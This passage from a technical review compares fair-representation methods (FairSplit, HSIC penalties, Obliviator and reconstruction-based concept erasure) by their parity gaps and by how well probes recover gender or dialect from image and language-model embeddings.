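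Shkabrii and colleagues also varied the base-rate gap while holding the task and hyperparameters fixed. With a base-rate gap of 5 points, FairSplit cut the parity gap from 4.0 to 0.7 points and lost 0.9 points of AP. With a base-rate gap of 45 points, it cut the parity gap from 45.7 to 20.3 points and lost 6.7 points of AP.

### Whether HSIC training missed a better encoder

Comparing HSIC on the whole embedding with FairSplit bears most directly on the optimisation question. On CelebA, the whole embedding had 512 coordinates and the Fair Space had 334 on average. A plain HSIC encoder could reproduce FairSplit's Fair Space by outputting zero in the other 178 coordinates. Yet its parity gap was 26.6 points, compared with 18.3 for FairSplit, at almost the same AP. This suggests that plain gradient training missed a fairer encoder that the network could represent.

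Most of the improvement came from moving information about S out of the Fair Space, rather than from the smaller dimension alone. Going from 512 to 334 coordinates reduces √d in the bound by only 19%. Adding the mask without a loss on the Sensitive Space lowered the gap to 22.2 ± 2.4 points, and adding the losses on that space lowered it to 18.3. When Shkabrii and colleagues instead removed the HSIC penalty on the Fair Space, the gap was 51.7 ± 26.6, about as large as without treatment.

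The comparison still doesn't prove that optimisation explains the difference, because the paper doesn't report the plain HSIC loss for both encoders. FairSplit's extra terms may lead to a solution with a smaller parity gap but a higher HSIC loss. In that case, the difference would come from the choice of loss rather than from a failure of gradient training to minimise it.

Training may also have stopped too soon. Each CelebA run lasted 150 steps on minibatches of 128 photographs, so it used at most 19,200 photographs, less than a tenth of the dataset. The fairness methods trained on classification alone for the first 50 steps, which left only 100 for the fairness loss. The experiment therefore tests which method improves fairness quickly, not which has the best optimum. Longer runs from several starting points would show whether the difference persists.

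In the earlier Gaussian-kernel example, an encoder that had first learned the task stayed at a bad local minimum after the HSIC penalty was added. But in preliminary experiments, Shkabrii and colleagues found that fairness penalties worked better when they added them to a classifier that had already learned the task. Getting stuck as in that example therefore doesn't seem typical of these networks.

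### Imbalanced groups and other networks

FairSplit's advantage over HSIC on predictions nearly disappeared when one gender made up only 5% of the CelebA training data. Shkabrii and colleagues kept every method's hyperparameters the same.

| Method | Parity gap, original data | Parity gap, 95/5 split |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 52.8 ± 0.8 | 54.0 ± 0.4 |
| Adversary on predictions | 45.9 ± 3.4 | 52.3 ± 2.7 |
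| HSIC on predictions | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 19.4 ± 1.9 |
| FairSplit | 18.3 ± 1.1 | 18.2 ± 1.6 |

The adversary had almost no effect under imbalance. An adversary that always guesses the majority gender is right 95% of the time, so it may have given the encoder little training signal. HSIC on predictions improved, which is odd because, with an unnormalised penalty and a linear kernel on S, the same difference between groups should add only about 1/26 as much to the loss as before. Perhaps the baseline also normalises its penalty, but the paper doesn't explain the improvement.

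FairSplit worked with other networks too, though not equally well. With the same hyperparameters, it cut the CelebA gap by 65% with a ResNet-18 encoder but by only 38% with EfficientNetV2-S. When a non-linear classifier, which the bound doesn't cover, replaced the linear one, the gap was 23.1 ± 3.6 points, compared with 53.7 ± 1.9 for an untreated model with the same kind of classifier.

Shkabrii and colleagues ran the test that is most useful to a company that sells vectors. They took two CLIP models and DINOv2, an image model trained without labels, and trained a small network on each model's frozen features to predict high cheekbones, with a Fair Space that hid gender. They then froze these networks too and fitted a new linear classifier on each to predict whether the person was young, without using gender labels.

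| Frozen model | Parity gap, untreated | Parity gap, FairSplit | AP, untreated | AP, FairSplit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 9.1 ± 1.3 | 96.5 | 93.1 |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 23.4 ± 0.4 | 12.2 ± 2.4 | 96.6 | 93.6 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14 | 23.5 ± 0.4 | 9.1 ± 1.8 | 95.2 | 90.9 |

FairSplit roughly halved the gap on a task the Fair Space was not trained for, and lost three to four points of AP. This is closer to what a data company needs than a penalty on one model's predictions. However, the result covers only one new task, and the comparison includes neither an adversary nor plain HSIC.

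It also leaves out K-T_Opt, although an exact solution is practical when the features are frozen. The CLIP features came from the FairerCLIP project, which two of K-T_Opt's creators worked on. Running K-T_Opt and gradient training on these features, with the same objective and number of dimensions, would give the comparison that the 2022 experiments lacked.

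## Whether a low HSIC stops someone from recovering the sensitive attribute

A small parity gap means that one classifier treats the groups alike. A company that sells vectors also needs to know whether an employer could infer an applicant's gender from them. Companies usually test this by training a probe to predict gender from the frozen encoder's vectors for people whose gender they know, then scoring the probe on other people.

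The usual score is balanced accuracy, the average of the probe's accuracy on each group. Guessing gives 50% with two groups and 25% with four. Plain accuracy can be no better than always guessing the majority group, even when Z reveals a good deal about the sensitive attribute. In an example from Madras and colleagues, Z is one bit and the minority is 5% of the population. A probe that assigns everyone with Z = 1 to the minority has a balanced accuracy of 68.5%.

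If there are two groups and an employer hires by the probe's predictions, the parity gap is twice the probe's balanced accuracy minus 100 percentage points, which restates McNamara and colleagues' formula. A successful probe therefore proves that Z permits at least that much discrimination. Failure is much weaker evidence, because a better probe might succeed.

### Attributes that survived adversarial training

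In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text encoders against an adversary that tried to predict a demographic attribute, and the adversary's accuracy on development data fell to chance. They then trained a new classifier on the encoded sentences, and it predicted the attribute substantially better than chance on the same data. This happened across several tasks, demographic attributes and datasets, and they advised against relying on adversarial training to remove sensitive information.

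*Adversarial removal of demographic attributes revisited*, a follow-up by Barrett, Kementchedjhieva, Elazar and colleagues, points out that the 2018 study tested its classifier on held-out data from the same dataset it was trained on. The classifier did poorly on new samples from the same domain and on other domains. An employer only sees new applicants, so the 2018 result may overstate what an employer could recover. The encoders may still have been unsafe, since a classifier fitted to fresh samples might have found other traces of the attribute.

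There is also a theoretical reason to expect the sensitive attribute S to survive encoding. If a deterministic encoder never gives two different inputs the same vector, the vector contains exactly as much information about S as the input did, because someone could in principle invert the encoder. *10 Years of Fair Representations* (2024) warns that common network designs have this property, and lists random or coarsely rounded representations as ways to avoid it. An encoder can also remove information by dropping dimensions. For example, if it receives two unrelated inputs and outputs only the second, nobody can recover the first. The paper recommends testing separately whether decisions are fair and whether the attribute is hidden, because a method can make decisions fair without hiding the attribute.

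### What probes found in FairSplit's representations

FairSplit is an example. Shkabrii and colleagues probed its Fair Space, the coordinates that the classifier receives, using a logistic regression and a network with two hidden layers of 256 units.

On frozen CLIP features, the linear probe predicted gender with a balanced accuracy of only 50–64% across four targets. The network reached 89.0% when the target was "young", 94.8% for wavy hair, 95.9% for smiling and 97.2% for high cheekbones. Smiling is only weakly related to gender in CelebA, so it should have been possible to hide gender without losing much accuracy on that target.

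On the CelebA model with a ResNet-18 encoder, even the linear probe reached 88.2%, compared with 85.7% for a linear probe on the untreated model's full embedding. The network reached 94.5%. FairSplit cut the parity gap by about two thirds without making gender any harder for a linear probe to find. This is possible because the classifier combines the coordinates to best predict "attractive", while the probe can combine them to best separate men from women. The bound on FairSplit's parity gap doesn't restrict the probe either, because a probe can use much larger weights than the classifier.

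Shkabrii and colleagues also probed the embeddings of other methods on Adult, on UTKFace face photographs with three racial groups, and on COMPAS with four groups defined by gender and age. These are balanced accuracies in percent.

| Method | Adult: linear | Adult: network | UTKFace: linear | UTKFace: network | COMPAS: linear | COMPAS: network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 71.7 | 79.1 | 69.4 | 68.2 | 45.1 | 48.5 |
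| Adversary on predictions | 80.0 | 80.1 | 70.0 | 66.4 | 48.7 | 47.8 |
| HSIC on predictions | 72.0 | 78.6 | 64.8 | 62.2 | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| FairSplit | 60.5 | 78.5 | 48.9 | 60.6 | 25.3 | 35.2 |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 33 | 33 | 25 | 25 |

FairSplit is clearly the best against linear probes. Against the network, the results for all nine models tested on Adult, including the untreated one, are within 2.1 points of one another. On UTKFace, FairSplit's lead over HSIC is smaller than the spread across seeds. COMPAS is the only dataset where FairSplit hides much more than the others, and the network still does ten points better than guessing there.

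The comparison is a little unfair to methods that penalise only the predictions, since their losses don't penalise gender information in the embedding. On Adult, the adversary even made gender easier to recover with the linear probe. This may be because a network needs to represent gender to cancel its effect. The toy model of Zhang and colleagues, for example, became fair by relying on u − S.

### Why the HSIC penalty left so much behind

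FairSplit's penalty uses a Gaussian kernel, so if it were exactly zero, no probe could do better than guessing. Training never reaches zero because the penalty competes with the classification loss. Shkabrii and colleagues chose the penalty's weight based on the parity gap and average precision, not on what a probe could recover. They state that FairSplit reduces dependence but does not remove it entirely.

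The HSIC estimates are also rough. Each training step computes HSIC from 128 photographs, or from 1,024 vectors for the frozen models, using the estimator that is biased in small samples. Once most of the dependence is gone, the sampling error can easily be larger than the dependence that remains.

More fundamentally, a probe can recover the sensitive attribute well even when HSIC is small, particularly in many dimensions. Suppose Z has 174 independent, normally distributed coordinates, as many as FairSplit kept for one of the CLIP models. Every coordinate has mean zero, with a variance of 1.1 for men and 0.9 for women. A linear probe gets a balanced accuracy of at most about 51%. But men's vectors are slightly longer on average, and a probe that uses only the vector's length gets about 82%, because length combines the small differences in variance across all 174 coordinates. With equal numbers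 of men and women, a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 5 on Z and a linear kernel on gender, HSIC is 0.00003. At a penalty weight of 1, removing this dependence would lower the encoder's loss by only 0.00003, so almost any gain in classification would lower it more.

FairSplit normalises its penalty, which would give a larger value here, but the regularisation this requires again gives little weight to the weakest components. The example also fits the results on CLIP, where the linear probe did little better than guessing and the network nearly always succeeded. A wide Gaussian kernel responds most strongly to differences between the groups' means, so training should remove those differences first. This explanation is only a guess so far, but it could be tested by probing encoders trained with narrower kernels.

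FairSplit makes predictions fairer when a simple classifier is trained for an ordinary task, but it doesn't remove the sensitive attribute. An employer who used the network probe on the ResNet-18 vectors as a hiring rule would have a parity gap of 89 points. Shkabrii and colleagues advise protecting the model's parameters when the attribute must stay private, because the Sensitive Space contains it, but judging by their own probes, the Fair Space needs protecting too.

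### Obliviator: erasing an attribute in rounds

A method designed to remove the sensitive attribute brings attempts to recover it much closer to guessing. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) start from the vectors of a pretrained language model and transform them in repeated rounds, each with two steps.

The first step trains a small network, with one hidden layer of 256 units, to minimise

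HSIC(Z, S) − τ₁ · HSIC(Z, Y) − τ₂ · HSIC(Z, X) − τ₃ · HSIC(Z, Xᵢ),

where X is the original vector and Xᵢ is the input to round i. The term with Y keeps information about the target and drops out if there are no target labels. The terms with X and Xᵢ are there because HSIC adds many kinds of dependence into one number. Something useful that contributes little to the dependence on Y may contribute more to the dependence on X, and so have a better chance of surviving.

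The second step solves an eigenvalue problem. It finds the functions of Z that covary most with Y, X and Xᵢ, among those that have zero covariance with every function of S. The values of these functions become the input to the next round. Alone, this step would protect only against linear probes on the new coordinates, for the same reason that Dep can miss dependence in K-T_Opt. The HSIC term in the next round has to reduce any dependence that remains.

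They compute HSIC on all the data at once with random Fourier features, which they found consistently worked better than exact kernels on minibatches. They first normalise each vector so that rescaling can't change the result.

The rounds matter a lot. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network on the same loss, with one or four hidden layers, accuracy at predicting gender and accuracy on the task both fell at first and then oscillated, and gender accuracy never fell to the rate of guessing. This is some of the better evidence that plain gradient training on an HSIC loss stops short of what is achievable, but it isn't conclusive, because a chain of encoders can represent functions that one network can't, and they compared accuracies rather than final losses. They also don't claim to have found the optimum. The problem is still non-convex, and they describe guaranteeing optimal non-linear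 erasure as an open problem.

#### Datasets, probes and results

Bias in Bios contains short biographies, each labelled with the person's gender and one of 28 professions, and 53.7% are of men. The two DIAL datasets contain tweets, with dialect as a stand-in for race. The target in one is whether the tweet is happy or sad, and in the other whether it mentions another user. The vectors came from BERT, GPT-2, DeepSeek and Llama models.

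Akbari and colleagues ran ten probes on every representation and reported the highest accuracy. Three were networks with two hidden layers, trained from different seeds, and seven were support vector machines with Gaussian kernels and different settings. Obliviator brought the highest accuracy close to the majority rate on all three datasets. When BERT was fine-tuned for the task, the best of the earlier methods left it 12 to 14 points above that rate. One of the earlier methods trains against an adversary, so Elazar and Goldberg's warning still seems to apply.

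Obliviator spent most of its running time removing the last few points of gender accuracy. On ordinary BERT vectors, without target labels, it took 483 seconds to reduce that accuracy from 99.4% to chance, and 324 of those seconds were spent below 60%. On fine-tuned vectors, it spent 4,226 of 4,364 seconds below 63%. FairSplit's CelebA model trained with its fairness loss for only 100 steps, so it is not surprising that a probe could still recover gender.

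How much task accuracy falls depends heavily on how S and Y are related. Akbari and colleagues tested this by varying the share of African-American English among happy tweets, with the opposite share among sad ones. They erased race from the vectors of DeepMoji, a model trained on emoji, without using sentiment labels. The table compares the original vectors with the erased vectors on which the best race probe scored 55%.

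| Share among happy tweets | Sentiment accuracy, before | Sentiment accuracy, after | Parity gap, before | Parity gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.5% | 10.8 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 75.6% | 69.6% | 22.7 | 6.0 |
| 70% | 74.2% | 62.8% | 31.1 | 6.5 |
| 80% | 72.4% | 57.8% | 37.5 | 6.7 |

Erasing dialect barely hurt sentiment prediction when the two were unrelated, but hurt it badly when they were strongly related. Akbari and colleagues attribute this to the skewed sample, which they say gives a biased estimate of the true dependence. But if happy and sad tweets are equally common, an 80% share also means that the proportion of happy tweets differs by 60 points between dialects, so independence from dialect would make sentiment prediction much worse even with a perfect estimate.

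### Keeping information by reconstruction

In October 2026, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, kept HSIC for removing the attribute but dropped it for preserving everything else. Their encoder turns a language model's vector X into Z, and a decoder tries to rebuild X from Z and S together. The loss is

average squared reconstruction error + λ · HSIC(Z, S).

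Because the decoder receives S separately, Z doesn't need to contain it. If Z is a deterministic function of X and independent of S, then

I(X; Z) = H(X|S) − H(X|Z, S),

where I is mutual information. The first term on the right is fixed by the data, so Z retains the most information when Z and S together leave the least uncertainty about X. Good reconstruction therefore does what Obliviator's extra HSIC terms are meant to do.

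They object to those terms because a higher HSIC between X and Z doesn't always mean more information. They prove this by shrinking Z, which can bring HSIC arbitrarily close to zero while leaving the mutual information unchanged. Obliviator's normalisation helps, but they argue that it doesn't solve the problem in general. They say HSIC is still suitable for removing information, because HSIC and mutual information are both zero exactly when the variables are independent.

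That defence works only when the penalty is exactly zero, so the shrinking example is still a problem when the penalty is small but positive. Simai and colleagues reduce the risk by scaling each Z to length 1 and recomputing the bandwidth from the median distance in each minibatch. Their minibatches hold 16,384 vectors, so the usual HSIC estimate is far less biased than it would be with a minibatch of 128.

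They also prove that perfect reconstruction and exact independence together give the most informative representation that hides S. The theorem assumes that everything in X apart from S is independent of S, which is false for biographies if some professions are mostly male. They acknowledge that it also doesn't establish whether training reaches the two conditions. When they gradually broke the assumption in a simulation, the probe still did no better than guessing, and the encoder lost only information related to S.

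#### Results against Obliviator

Simai and colleagues tested both methods with a probe with five hidden layers. They trained it three times on each representation and kept the highest accuracy. The table gives approximate results on Bias in Bios, where always guessing "man" is right 53.7% of the time.

| Language model | Gender accuracy | Profession accuracy, original vectors | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
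|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56% | 81% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | 58% | – | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | 57% | 85% | 76% | 50–70% |
| LLaMA | 63% | 83% | 81% | 66–74% |

The two figures for Obliviator are for runs without and with profession labels, respectively. The newer method kept more profession accuracy without using those labels. On BERT, its profession accuracy fell by about seven points when gender was nearly hidden, compared with 20 to 25 points for Obliviator. The LLaMA result is less impressive than it looks, because the probe's accuracy was still nine points above guessing.

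These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Simai and colleagues report the training run with the best trade-off out of five, whereas Akbari and colleagues reported their worst run. Simai and colleagues selected runs this way for both methods in the table, so it affects the comparison less than the absolute numbers.

Other kinds of probe mostly gave similar results. On the biographies encoded with BERT, a support vector machine scored 54.3%, a four-layer network 55.6% and a nearest-neighbour classifier 56.8%. On the tweets labelled for mentions, however, the network scored only 52.9% and the nearest-neighbour classifier 57.3%. The two dialects are equally common in those tweets, so an employer using the nearest-neighbour classifier could produce a parity gap of about 15 points.

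Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly. They computed the exact HSIC on held-out tweets, then shuffled the dialect labels 500 times to see how large HSIC gets by chance. At the 5% level, the test should reject independence about one time in 20 when independence is true.

| Tweets in each test | Rejections, mentions | Rejections, sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
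| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

On the original BERT vectors, every test rejected independence even with 1,000 tweets. Erasure reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 84 for mentions and 67 for sentiment, but some dependence remained, which tests on only 1,000 tweets would have missed. A significant test doesn't mean that anyone can identify individuals reliably, and the probe results suggest that they can't. Still, the most we can say for either method is that it brings the probes close to guessing.

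### What a convincing test needs

A company should keep two groups of people out of the encoder's training data, one to fit the probes and one to score them. Shkabrii and colleagues scored their probes on new people but fitted them to the vectors of people the encoder had trained on. An encoder may hide gender better for those people than for new ones. If so, a probe fitted to new applicants could predict gender more accurately than theirs did.

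An evaluation should also try several kinds of probe. When Akbari and colleagues tested a four-layer encoder trained in a single step, their neural network probes performed at chance, but a support vector machine reached about 80% accuracy. After they reduced the number of dimensions, the networks did about as well as the support vector machine, so the information had been there but the networks had failed to learn it. It helps to run each probe on the original vectors first, where the attribute is easy to find, to check that the probe can find it.

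The size of the test set limits how well a probe's accuracy can be distinguished from guessing. With two equal groups and a probe near guessing, the standard error of balanced accuracy is about 50/√n percentage points, or 1.6 points for 1,000 test people and 0.5 for 10,000. A true balanced accuracy of 52%, enough for a parity gap of four points, would be hard to distinguish from guessing with 1,000 people. The problem is worse when one group is small, because a test set of 1,000 has only about 50 people from a group that makes up 5% of the population.

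The attacker should know how the encoder works but have had no part in tuning it. In a test on toxic language, Simai and colleagues applied an earlier method that shifts and rescales vectors to match another group's mean and covariance. A probe found toxicity in the altered vectors with 71.3% accuracy, but after they undid the transformation, a new probe reached 84.9%. A rival team has tested Obliviator with its own probes, which is close to an outside attack, and got only about 56% on BERT's representations of biographies. Only the designers of the October method have probed it.
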